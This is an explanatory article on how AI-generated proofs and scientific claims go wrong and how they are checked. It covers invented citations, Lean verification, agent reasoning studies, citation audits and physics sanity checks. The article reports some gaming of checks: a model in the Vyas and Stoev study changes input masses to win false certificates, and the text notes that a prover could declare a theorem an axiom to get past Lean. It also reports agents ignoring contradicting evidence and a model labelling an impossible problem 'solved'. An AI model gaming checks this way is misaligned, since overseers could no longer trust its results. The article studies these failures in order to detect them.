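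A referee has to open the source to catch an invented citation. Another June solution to Guth's problem cited a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, and the supposed theorem was essentially the problem itself, restated as a known result.

Other mistakes are harder to see. One June solution cited a result that holds "almost everywhere" and used it as if it held everywhere, an error the organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to spot. They also noticed that the systems often spelled out routine steps but treated the hardest one briefly, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". A reader with limited time might check the hardest step first.

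Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tried to automate this with a program that searched for phrases like "well-known" and asked a language model whether each one hid an unproved claim. All five of its confirmed warnings were right, but it caught only four of the eight flawed proofs. The other four contained no verbal clue to the flaw, for example because the model that wrote the proof had applied a real theorem where its conditions fail.

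More elaborate AI referees may do better. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent flags possible errors and another tests whether they are real. OSVerify found a mistake in a number theory manuscript that three other AI systems had missed over 12 rounds of review. Liu helped develop OSVerify and chose the cases to illustrate what it can do, so we can't tell from them how often it misses mistakes or raises false alarms.

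### Correct answers from invalid proofs

Many mathematics tests mark only the final answer, which is much cheaper than paying an expert to read a proof. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) marks both. It now has 77 research-level problems, which models attempt with web search and mathematical software. The mathematician who wrote each problem grades the proof from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote it. When several people graded the same proofs, they agreed on this score about 90% of the time.

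GPT-5.4 gave complete solutions to 49% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 to 32%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Logical errors were the most common type of error, appearing in 40% of the responses from Claude Opus 4.6. Graders also found basic misunderstandings of mathematical concepts in 10% of all solutions. The models almost never declined to answer, as the theory of guessing predicts. Different models sometimes took the same invalid shortcut, so agreement between them was not good evidence that a step was right.

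GPT-5.4 scored 75% on questions with short final answers and 49% on complete proofs, though only 45 of the problems had both kinds of grade. A model can get the right answer from an incomplete or invalid proof. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but crossing out both threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong.

Schmitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between final-answer scores and proof grades, so a correct answer is only a moderate sign of a sound proof. Anyone who wants to reuse a model's method on another problem has to check the steps as well as the answer.

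### What AI proved in 2026

The same kind of system that invents lemmas also proved some of the most famous open statements in mathematics. Liu's notes list these results among others:

| Month in 2026 | Result | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Nine mathematicians verified the argument |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | Isabelle, a proof-checking program, confirmed it within a day |
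| August | Solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science | Lean checked all ten |
| August | A complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere | Lean checked a formal version |
| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Lean checked a proof of about 17 million lines |

These successes are compatible with a high error rate. If a system makes many attempts and a reliable check rejects the bad ones, the remaining proofs can be correct even when most attempts fail. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and roughly half of the manuscripts had not yet been verified. Within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. Still, a reader of an unverified manuscript could not easily tell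 whether it would later be withdrawn or revised.

### Hard to find, quick to check

Accepting the Jacobian counterexample required very little trust in the model that found it. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, such as the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant, computed from its partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches a small region around each point. For this map, it is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 everywhere. The map is also easy to undo, because an output (u, v) gives y = v and x = u − v².

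According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant can always be undone by another polynomial map, so it can never send two different points to the same place. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a three-dimensional map that has a constant nonzero determinant but does send different points to the same place. He found the map, whose polynomials have degree 7, with Claude Fable 5.

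To check the map, a person calculates nine partial derivatives, combines them into the determinant and confirms that everything except a constant cancels. The determinant has at most 1,330 coefficients, which algebra software can handle easily. The person then evaluates the map at two different points to see whether the outputs match. If the model had made up the map, one of these checks would have failed.

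Finding the map is much harder than checking it. Three polynomials of degree 7 in three variables have up to 360 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. The two-dimensional case, which interests experts most, remains open.

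### How Lean checks a proof

Most theorems have no such quick test. Nobody can confirm a statement about infinitely many numbers by trying them one at a time, so somebody has to check the argument. Lean can do this if a person or a model writes both the statement and the proof in its formal language. Here is a very short example:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

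The statement, between the second colon and `:=`, is that a + b = b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The proof, after `:=`, applies the theorem `Nat.add_comm` from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel looks up that theorem, n + m = m + n, substitutes a for n and b for m, and accepts the proof because the result matches the statement. If the proof ended in `b a` instead, the substitution would give b + a = a + b, which is also true but isn't the statement, so the kernel would reject the proof.

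The kernel of a proof assistant checks every step of a long proof. The result doesn't depend on whether a mathematician, a search program or an unreliable language model wrote the proof, or on how confident the writer sounds.

Lean therefore catches three of the four failure types. It reports an error if a proof uses a lemma that doesn't exist. It also requires a proof of any premise, such as "Φ⁴₃ is equivalent to the free field", and of the claim that each local step preserves the conditions for the next. An author can avoid proving a statement by declaring it an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. A model could even declare the whole theorem as an axiom. For this reason *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problems for testing AI provers, accepts a solution only if the kernel approves it and it uses no forbidden axioms. The kernel can also have bugs, and people have found and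 fixed at least one that a false proof could exploit.

Lean also makes it clear when a model has failed to prove something. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that an agent working with Lean resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent had no accepted proof for the other 344. A chatbot answering in English would probably have written convincing but false proofs for many of them.

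### What Lean cannot check

Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant, so an unnoticed change to the problem can still get through. Suppose someone writes the Jacobian conjecture in Lean but requires the determinant only to be constant, rather than constant and nonzero. The map that sends (x, y) to (x, 0) then disproves it, because its determinant is 0 everywhere and it sends (0, 0) and (0, 1) to the same point. Lean would correctly accept this disproof because the statement as written is false, but a mathematician would immediately notice that "nonzero" was missing.

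In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Its Lean certificate ran to about 230,000 lines. Liu reports that critics disputed whether the formal statement faithfully expressed the informal one. In OpenAI's October release, 42% of the results came with complete Lean certificates. Four days later, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

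Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking its proof. No person will read 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis, but a specialist can read the few lines that state it and the library definitions they rely on. The Navier–Stokes statement is harder to check because it has to specify what counts as a solution, how smooth the starting flow must be and which forces are allowed, and a small change to any of these can make the problem much easier.

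### Why experiments have no proof checker

Lean can check a proof completely because everything the proof depends on is in its files, but whether a pen stays level depends on a physical pen and hand. Someone could prove in Lean that a rod on a frictionless hinge swings down, and the kernel would accept the proof, but FatherPhi's pen would still stay level. The proof could include the strength of the grip as an assumption, but someone would have to measure it, and the measurement could be wrong or the next person's grip could be weaker.

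When a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow breaks down, the calculated speed grows without limit. Nobody expects real water to do this, even if a proof of the breakdown is perfect. The equations treat water as continuous, but at small enough distances it consists of separate molecules, so the equations stop describing it before the speed becomes infinite. Measurements are needed to show how closely real water matches the equations, because Lean can confirm only what follows from them.

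## Errors in scientific reasoning

A measurement can correct an agent's mistake only if the agent uses it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in eight areas of science and examined how they used the results. In one task, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique that shows how many hydrogen atoms a molecule has in each kind of position. The agent guessed that the molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated the ester's spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the matching signal in the real data came from three. "So this isn't isopropyl ester," the agent wrote. Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, explaining that simulations can have errors.

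### Results that agents collect and don't use

The study covered more than 25,000 runs. Some tasks were workflows with a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required agents to form hypotheses, for example to work out which metals were in a simulated test tube or to find the layout of a hidden electrical circuit from resistance measurements. Agents handled the simpler workflows reliably, but even the best scored below 60% on the hardest versions of identifying metals and molecules. On these two kinds of task, the chance that an agent would succeed every time fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

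Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two agent designs. The ReAct design has the model write out its reasoning between tool calls, while the other lets it call tools without doing so. The choice of design made little difference to success. The study's best-known figures, on reasoning, come from only 626 traces, all from ReAct agents because the others don't reliably write out their reasoning.

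Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled each step in these traces as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement and so on, and had to quote the words that supported each label. It then linked related steps, such as a test to the evidence it produced, or evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. A trace counted as ignoring evidence if some evidence had no link to any later reasoning, and as containing an untested claim if a hypothesis had no link to a test.

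| What the trace contained | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the agent never used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A claim that the agent never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| A hypothesis that the agent revised after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Claude was the most successful of the three models, yet it ignored evidence in the largest share of traces. One reason may be that it made the most tool calls, and a trace is counted if the agent ignores even one result. An agent that gets 22 results per trace and overlooks 5% of them at random will overlook at least one result in 68% of its traces (1 − 0.95²²). So the 68% does not mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence.

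Every tool output was also labeled as evidence, even lists of files, which a careful scientist wouldn't always refer back to either. This may be why the rate was higher in workflow tasks (82%) than in tasks that needed hypotheses (60%).

The 26% is also easy to misread because it is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. Claude revised a hypothesis in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%.

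Three experts reviewed 25 of the labelled traces and agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels and links. But they were grading links Claude had drawn, so their review is weaker evidence about the links it missed. Claude was told to leave out a link when unsure, and it read the traces in windows of 20 messages, so it could miss an agent using a result much later. Missed links would make the agents look worse on all four figures in the table. The study is good evidence that agents leave results unused and claims untested, but its percentages are rough.

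Ríos-García and colleagues conclude more strongly that the knowledge such agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". Even if they are right, a separate check can justify that knowledge, as Lean does for proofs.

### Have newer models improved?

All three models are now old. When Science News covered the study, it was unclear how agents would do with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering (though GPT-OSS-120B is arguably one). Newer agents complete more scientific tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science is a set of 70 tasks from researchers' own work, and at its launch the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, completed 30.0% of them, according to Terminal-Bench. GPT-6 Astra now completes 68.1% on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard. But these scores measure whether an agent finishes a task, which it can do without understanding why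 its solution works.

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, looked for this in seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. They gave each agent a simulated organism with 20 invented genes and a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The fault pushed at least one of three measurable traits out of its healthy range. The agent could raise, lower or block genes and see how the traits changed. After that, it had to name the fault and then propose a treatment. Because the researchers had built the organisms, a program could mark every answer without a language model as judge.

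Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but diagnosed only 55% of them. An agent can cure an organism without finding the fault, because changing another gene may compensate for it.

Lack of evidence doesn't explain most of the wrong diagnoses. In 43 of the 60 organisms in the full study, another fault could have caused the same symptoms, but an available experiment would distinguish it from the true one. Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, yet they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent suspected the gene G008 and ran three experiments on it, all of which favoured the true fault. It still named G008 after fourteen more experiments, though its treatment worked.

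Gogleva and colleagues gave the models complete experimental records. When the models were also given two candidate faults and the results each one predicted, they chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. When the researchers withheld the predictions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models nearly always picked one of the two candidates, so guessing would score about 50%. They could recognise decisive evidence but had trouble working out what each explanation implied. A person can help by writing down what each explanation predicts and comparing the results with those predictions.

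The models were also poor at recognising inconclusive results. When two possible faults would have produced almost the same reading, the models called the result inconclusive only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually chose the fault whose predicted reading was slightly closer to the observed one.

These failure rates may not carry over to real biology, and the companies have since released newer models. Still, the study supports the main finding of Ríos-García and colleagues without relying on a language model's labels.

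One possible remedy, described in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), is to have the agent give each hypothesis a probability when it proposes it and another after it has seen the evidence. In the paper's experiments, evidence did not overturn the hypotheses that the agent had rated as likely from the start. Those hypotheses may have been good, or the agent may not have tested them hard enough. The probabilities alone can't show which explanation is right, but they help readers identify hypotheses to test again.

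### Hypotheses about genes and drugs

Researchers can grade a diagnosis of a simulated organism because they know the fault. For real biology, *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) takes the correct answers from papers too recent for the tested models to have learned from. Its benchmark, TruthHypo, has 2,024 questions. In each one, the model has to classify a pair, such as a chemical and a gene, as positively related, negatively related or unrelated.

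GPT-4o got 61.8% right from memory, and 67.0% when it also received relevant older papers and entries from a database of known relations. The same kind of added material lowered the score of the small model Llama-3.1-8B from 43.2% to 39.6%. A program that always gave the most common answer for each type of pair would have scored 41.0%.

The models were better at detecting that two things were related than at predicting how. They had always predicted the right direction of change in Zhang's Decay World, but that world followed one simple rule. Whether a chemical raises or lowers a gene's activity can depend on many interacting parts of a cell.

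Xiong and colleagues also built KnowHD, a program that estimates whether a hypothesis is a hallucination by examining the reasoning behind it. KnowHD splits the reasoning into single claims, searches papers and the database for each one, and asks a language model whether the material it finds fully supports the claim. The groundedness score is the share of claims with support:

groundedness = supported claims / all claims

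Groundedness is the share of a hypothesis's claims that have support, so a hypothesis with support for four of its five claims scores 80%. On questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini was right 61.0% of the time overall and 72.8% when groundedness was above 80%. The score is useful, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses scoring above 80% were still wrong.

Using the score to choose among five hypotheses for each question raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 59.9% to 63.4% when it had outside papers and the database. Without them, a simple majority vote among the five did better. In a separate test on open-ended hypotheses, experts compared 54 pairs and judged the better-grounded hypothesis more likely to be true in 59% of them, or about 32. This is weak support, because 27 would be expected by chance and the experts gave opinions without running experiments.

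A more basic problem with checking new ideas against old papers is that some of the reasoning behind a really new hypothesis may have no support yet. TruthHypo's answer key has a similar gap, because "unrelated" only means that the database records no direct relation. A model that correctly predicted an undiscovered relation would be marked wrong.

### The same constraints as equations and as reports

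Before a model can weigh conflicting results, it has to determine which ones are comparable. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) isolates this step with a puzzle in which some of 12 laboratories have accidentally swapped increases and decreases throughout their records, and the model has to work out which ones.

The clues come from experiments that two laboratories both ran. If their reports agree, either both laboratories swapped their records or neither did. If the reports disagree, exactly one did. Let x be 1 for a laboratory with swapped records and 0 for any other, and let ⊕ (XOR) give 0 when two values match and 1 when they differ. Three comparisons might then give:

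x_A ⊕ x_B = 0, x_B ⊕ x_C = 0, x_A ⊕ x_C = 1

The constraints "A matches B", "B matches C" and "A does not match C" can't all hold, because the first two imply that A matches C. The best answer is the one that satisfies the most constraints. Each of the 48 full puzzles had 24 constraints. The best answer satisfied 23 of them, the second-best satisfied 22, and no other answer satisfied more than 21.

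The researchers gave the models the same constraints first as equations and then as laboratory reports, chosen so that the rival answer fitted expected biology better. For instance, two laboratories might report that a virus-like molecule reduced the activity of an immune gene that it normally increases. If both reports change to "increased", the constraint stays the same because the laboratories still agree, but the result is no longer surprising. The researchers reversed pairs of reports in this way to make a version in which biology favoured neither answer.

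| How the model received the constraints | GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best answer | Claude Opus 5 chose the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | 90% | 96% |
| Reports in which biology favoured the rival | 65% | 27% |
| Reports in which biology favoured neither | 77% | 79% |
| Reports favouring the rival, with a request to formalise the problem | 88% | 44% |
| The same reports and request, plus a sentence saying that two laboratories ran each experiment | 85% | 92% |

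Claude could clearly solve the puzzle. But when biology favoured the rival, it chose the rival in 71% of cases, compared with 2% when biology was neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol's 12-point difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Some other models were affected more strongly. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 92% of the puzzles as equations and none of the 48 when biology favoured the rival.

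A biologist who read many surprising reports would have some reason to suspect swapped records, and Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the constraints is always better science. But this puzzle's instructions allowed for only one inconsistent comparison, and the rival answer breaks two constraints.

Adding one sentence about the design of the experiments, which didn't identify the pairs or give away the answer, raised Claude's score from 44% to 92%. This seems to conflict with the finding of Ríos-García and colleagues that agent design hardly matters, but their two designs differed in how the model called tools, not in the information it had about the experiments. Someone using a model to review conflicting papers could list which measurements are comparable before asking for a verdict. However, the puzzles are artificial, and real papers rarely come in such neat pairs.

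### What reaches the literature

Authors may catch a model's errors before publishing. Checking references is one way to measure how many they miss, because anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They searched for each title in large databases, then looked up the titles they hadn't found on Google Scholar.

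Some real references fail such a search because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured the failure rate before language models were widely used and counted only the excess over it. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. With this method they can estimate how many references are invented, but they can't be certain which ones.

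By August 2025, the excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the collections and 1.9% in SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. Most of the growth came from papers with only a small share of bad references. When bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references later appeared in journals, 85% of the non-existent references were still there.

These rates are much lower than the 20% to 91% of references that were invented in experiments where researchers asked models to supply them. Unlike those experiments, which measured the models' direct output, the audit measured what remained after authors had mixed the models' suggestions with their own references and perhaps checked some of them.

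Studies of fabricated citations in published papers can disagree widely. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the audit by Zhao and colleagues with a study in *The Lancet*. The *Lancet* study found 4,046 fabricated citations in PubMed Central papers from 2023 to early 2026, while the audit estimated twice that number for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* study verified only references with a DOI or PubMed identifier, which an invented reference may lack, and it counted individual fabrications, whereas the audit estimated an excess. Both studies found a steep rise in fabricated citations.

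A citation error is different from a false finding. A database search can usually show in seconds that a reference doesn't exist, but the sentence it supports may still be true. For example, a paper can cite an invented source for the correct boiling point of a liquid. A paper with a perfect reference list can still draw a false conclusion or report a result that nobody obtained. Zhao and colleagues add that authors more often cite a real paper for something it doesn't say, which is harder to detect because it requires reading the paper.

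Invented references are a useful warning sign. The rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, although the moderators do not systematically check references. But a reference list without invented entries is only weak evidence that a paper's findings are true.

### Why there is no single hallucination rate

It is tempting to combine these results into one figure for how often models are wrong about science. But each study counts something different:

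| Study | What counts as an error | Counted per | How the researchers identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent traces | At least one unused result, for the 68% figure | Trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 labels the steps |
| Simulated organisms | The wrong fault | Session | A program compares it with the true fault |
| TruthHypo | A relation that differs from later papers | Question | A program compares it with a database |
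| Laboratory reports | A wrong answer for any of the 12 laboratories | Puzzle | A program has scored all 4,096 possible answers |
| Citation audit | A title that no database has, beyond the earlier failure rate | Reference | Searches and a statistical estimate |

Suppose an agent runs 22 experiments and ignores one result, but tests its hypothesis properly and identifies the right molecule. It then writes a paper with 40 references, one of them invented. Its error rate is 100% by the trace study's measure, because its only trace contains unused evidence. The rate is 0% if only the final answer is scored, and 2.5% if references are counted. All three figures are correct, but averaging them would be meaningless. Even figures from the same study can't be added together, because one trace may contain both unused evidence and an untested claim.

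The choice of labeller can change a measured hallucination rate as much as the choice of model. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automatic checker flagged 606 statements as possible hallucinations. An audit found that 284 were hallucinations and 235 were mistakes by the checker. Most of the rest involved differences between sources or versions of the guidelines. The raw count was therefore more than double the number of hallucinations. Of the distinct errors that experts confirmed, 42% were wrong numerical thresholds and only 10% were invented attributions, so a search for fake references would have missed most of the errors.

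Accuracy also depends on the task. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning how to make a molecule and 0.23 on identifying one from NMR data, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. An overall average would underrate the model for planning a synthesis and greatly overrate it for reading a spectrum. Yet most papers on hallucination report a single error rate without separating the kinds of error, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*.

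A person given a claim by a model wants to know how likely that claim is to be false. That probability depends on the question, the model, the evidence the model had, and whether somebody has already discarded the worst attempts, so none of these percentages provides it.

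## Restating a claim and checking it against known equations

To check a claim from a model, a person first has to restate it precisely enough that a test could refute it. "Heavier springs bounce more slowly" is hard to refute because almost any amount of slowing would fit it. A testable version specifies a quantity, the conditions, a predicted value, a tolerance and the result that would refute it.

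Here is a constructed example. A model writes, "The spring's own mass slows the bouncing. For a mass m on a spring of mass m_s and stiffness k, the period is T = 2π√((m + m_s/2)/k)." The formula is wrong, but not obviously. For a particular load and spring, the claim becomes:

| Part of the claim | Spring example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Time for the load to go down, up and back to where it started |
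| Conditions | Load of 0.2 kg; uniform spring of 0.06 kg and 20 N/m, fixed at the top; small bounces; negligible friction |
| Predicted value | 0.674 s |
| Tolerance | 0.005 s either way |
| Refuting result | A period below 0.669 s or above 0.679 s |

The quantity needs a full description, because a number can be right for one quantity and wrong for another. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, had 12 models do medical physics calculations and check other calculations for planted errors. A few of the planted errors gave a radiotherapy machine's setting for a whole course of treatment instead of one session. When a model saw only the final number, the prompt didn't specify which of the two it should be, so the "wrong" number was correct for the whole course. Nusrat noticed this only after running the tests. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports similar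 mistakes in models' own answers, with strong models sometimes calculating a different quantity from the one requested or giving a familiar textbook result in place of the actual one.

Writing out the conditions can reveal that they contradict each other. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models pairs of mechanics problems in which one changed detail made the second problem impossible. One pair described a loaded beam on a bed that can push but not pull. The beam's left end must lift by 3.49 millimetres, but in the impossible version a gauge showed it moving down by 2.84. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, solved the problem without the gauge reading and gave its answer the status "solved". Three recent models, including Fable, failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. Their explanations mentioned the flaw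 all 12 times, but a program that read only the status would have missed it.

The tolerance should be small enough to distinguish the claim from the alternatives. The correct period for this spring is about 0.660 seconds, only 2% below the model's figure, so the false claim would pass with a 5% tolerance. The checker doesn't know the correct period yet, but can calculate the period for other fractions of the spring's mass, such as 0.659 seconds for a third and 0.688 for two thirds, and choose a tolerance that distinguishes them.

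An answer can fall within a strict tolerance even when the calculation contains a mistake. In Nusrat's hardest questions on calibrating a radiation beam, the grader accepted answers within 0.5% of the reference. Leaving out either of two small corrections never pushed an answer outside that range. Giving the same guess for every question would also have passed 29% of them, so a pass was weak evidence of a correct calculation.

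It is best to write down what result would refute a claim before testing it. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 guide by the LessWrong writer eggsyntax for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot, recommends registering the prediction publicly before running the experiment. Plenty of good science, such as observational surveys, starts without a hypothesis, as one reader objected, but someone who already has a claim needs to know what would count against it.

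### Units and limiting cases

A unit check takes less than a minute. Stiffness is force per distance, so its unit is N/m, which equals kg/s². A mass divided by a stiffness therefore has the unit kg ÷ (kg/s²) = s², and its square root is in seconds, as a period should be. If the model had put the stiffness k in the numerator and the masses in the denominator, the result would have been in "per second" and failed the check.

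Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking of physics equations*, point out that matching units are necessary but not sufficient for an equation to be correct, because multiplying by a pure number doesn't change the units. A third, a half or seven times the spring's mass would all pass a unit check. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a system for analysing astronomical data, counts unit consistency as only the first level of physical validation.

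The next check is to test the formula in limits where the answer is known. If the spring has no mass, the period should be the textbook 2π√(m/k), and it is. If the spring is infinitely stiff, the load can't bounce, so the period should be zero, and it is. Neither limit tests the factor of one half, because the term containing it vanishes when the spring has no mass, and the whole period vanishes when the spring is infinitely stiff.

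Choosing a useful limit takes some judgement. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of an object falling through a thick fluid. The formula for the object's final speed goes to infinity as gravity does, which is plausible but only weak evidence that the formula is right.

A better limit removes the load instead. Only the spring's own mass is left, so the fraction of it used in the formula matters a great deal. A wave takes √(m_s/k) to travel the length of the spring, and the slowest oscillation of a spring with one free end lasts for four such trips, so its period is 4√(m_s/k). *The heavy spring at work* (Sparavigna, 2011) derives the same period from the wave equation. The model's formula gives 2π√(m_s/(2k)), or about 4.44√(m_s/k), which is 11% too long.

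So a checker who thinks of this limit and knows something about waves can show that the formula doesn't hold for every load. This doesn't prove that the half is wrong for a light spring, because the correct light-spring formula, which uses a third, also fails with no load. It gives 3.63√(m_s/k), which is 9% too short. Both formulas fail here because neither suits a spring that is heavy compared with its load.

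### Conservation laws and rough size

Conservation of energy refutes some claims immediately. A ball dropped from one metre can't bounce back to 1.2 metres unless something supplies the extra energy. The spring claim passes this test because a load that keeps bouncing to the same height every 0.674 seconds neither gains nor loses energy overall.

Energy is more useful if the checker calculates with it. Suppose the load is moving at speed v. The top of the spring is still and the bottom moves with the load, so a point a fraction s of the way down moves at about sv. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so the spring's total is:

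½ m_s v² × ∫₀¹ s² ds = ½ (m_s/3) v²

The spring therefore behaves as if a third of its mass were moving with the load. Averaging s instead of s² would give the model's answer of one half. Sparavigna shows that one half is the correct fraction for how far a loaded hanging spring stretches under the combined weight, which is (m + m_s/2)g/k. A model or a student could easily carry the fraction over from one formula to the other.

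The calculation assumes that the spring stretches evenly, which is nearly true for a light one. *Relativistic spring-mass system* (2018) derives the same factor of one third from the wave equation when the spring is much lighter than the load, and students who timed oscillations for *An undergraduate study of harmonic and parametric motion* (2012) also found one third. For this spring, Sparavigna's exact equation is p tan p = m_s/m = 0.3, which gives p ≈ 0.522 and a period of (2π/p)√(m_s/k) ≈ 0.6595 seconds, compared with 0.6590 seconds from the one-third approximation. The energy calculation shows the model's error, but it requires the checker to derive the formula again, which takes more knowledge than a quick test.

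In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) automate tests against physical laws. Their system splits a model's answer into single statements and checks each one as the model writes it. If a statement breaks a law, the model continues from the earlier statements that passed. They report that on a set of physics problems, 91.7% of the output was scientifically valid but only 50.1% of the answers were correct, so an answer can be wrong without breaking a physical law.

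The last quick check is to compare the size of the answer with a rough estimate. Hofmann and colleagues estimate the strength of sunlight by spreading the Sun's 4 × 10²⁶ watts over a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. This gives about 1,400 watts per square metre, or roughly the power of a toaster on each square metre. If a model answered 1.4 million, this estimate would be enough to reject it.

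The checker can set firm bounds on the spring's period. No part of the spring moves faster than the load, so the spring adds at most its own mass to the effective moving mass. The period must therefore be between 0.628 seconds, calculated without the spring's mass, and 0.716 seconds, calculated with all of it. Both the false value of 0.674 seconds and the true value of 0.660 seconds are within this range.

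In Nusrat's study, a size check that flagged any result outside the usual range for its type, without doing the calculation, caught 37% of the planted errors and flagged 5% of correct results. Such a check should do best on misplaced decimal points, which strong models still produce. Three of the nine answers that the grader rejected from the four best models were ten times too large or too small.

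*CMPhysBench* (2025), a set of problems in the physics of materials, recommends building checks of units, conservation laws and limiting cases into the way models generate answers. These checks could remove many errors, but they would probably miss a wrong fraction, like the one in the spring example, unless somebody chose the right limiting case.

### Letting fixed code decide

When a trusted equation already exists, a program can check every answer against it. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) describes such a system, called Physics-Anchored Certification. A language model proposes a design, such as the resistor and capacitor for an electrical filter, and sends it to an ordinary program that contains the relevant equations. If the design meets the goal, the program certifies it. Otherwise, it reports which law the design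 broke and by how much, and the model tries again. A run can also end with a verdict that the goal is impossible or that the program can't judge it.

Vyas and Stoev wrote ten achievable goals and five impossible ones for each of five fields, from drone rotors to drug particles. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced valid designs for 26 of the 50 achievable goals without the program and for 44 with it, typically after one or two attempts per design. Of the other six runs with the program, two timed out, three stalled without a verdict, and in one the model wrongly called the goal impossible.

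Part of the benefit could have come from letting the model decline. Without the program or the option to decline, the model gave designs that passed the equations for 7 of the 25 impossible goals, because it had changed something the goal fixed. When Vyas and Stoev allowed it to answer "impossible", the number fell to 2, but the model also refused 4 goals it could have met.

Even with a checking program, a model can obtain a false certificate if the program lets it supply the wrong things. One impossible goal was to verify that two objects, of 36 and 29 solar masses, have a chirp mass of 50 solar masses. The chirp mass determines how quickly the pitch of their gravitational waves rises as they spiral together:

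M_c = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

Here m₁m₂ is 1,044 and m₁ + m₂ is 65, so the chirp mass is 1,044^0.6 / 65^0.2 = 64.7/2.30, or 28.1 solar masses.

In one version of the system, the model sent the program two masses and a chirp mass, and the program checked whether they agreed. This allowed the model to change the masses. For example, two objects of 57.4 solar masses each have a chirp mass of 50 solar masses, so the program would issue a certificate even though they were the wrong pair of objects. Vyas and Stoev ran three goals of this kind five times each, and the model obtained a false certificate in 10 of the 15 trials.

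In the safer version, the program takes the masses 36 and 29 from the goal and calculates the chirp mass itself. The model can't supply or change these numbers. Neither of the two models tested obtained a false certificate in 80 trials, which covered all five fields and a bug that the researchers introduced on purpose.

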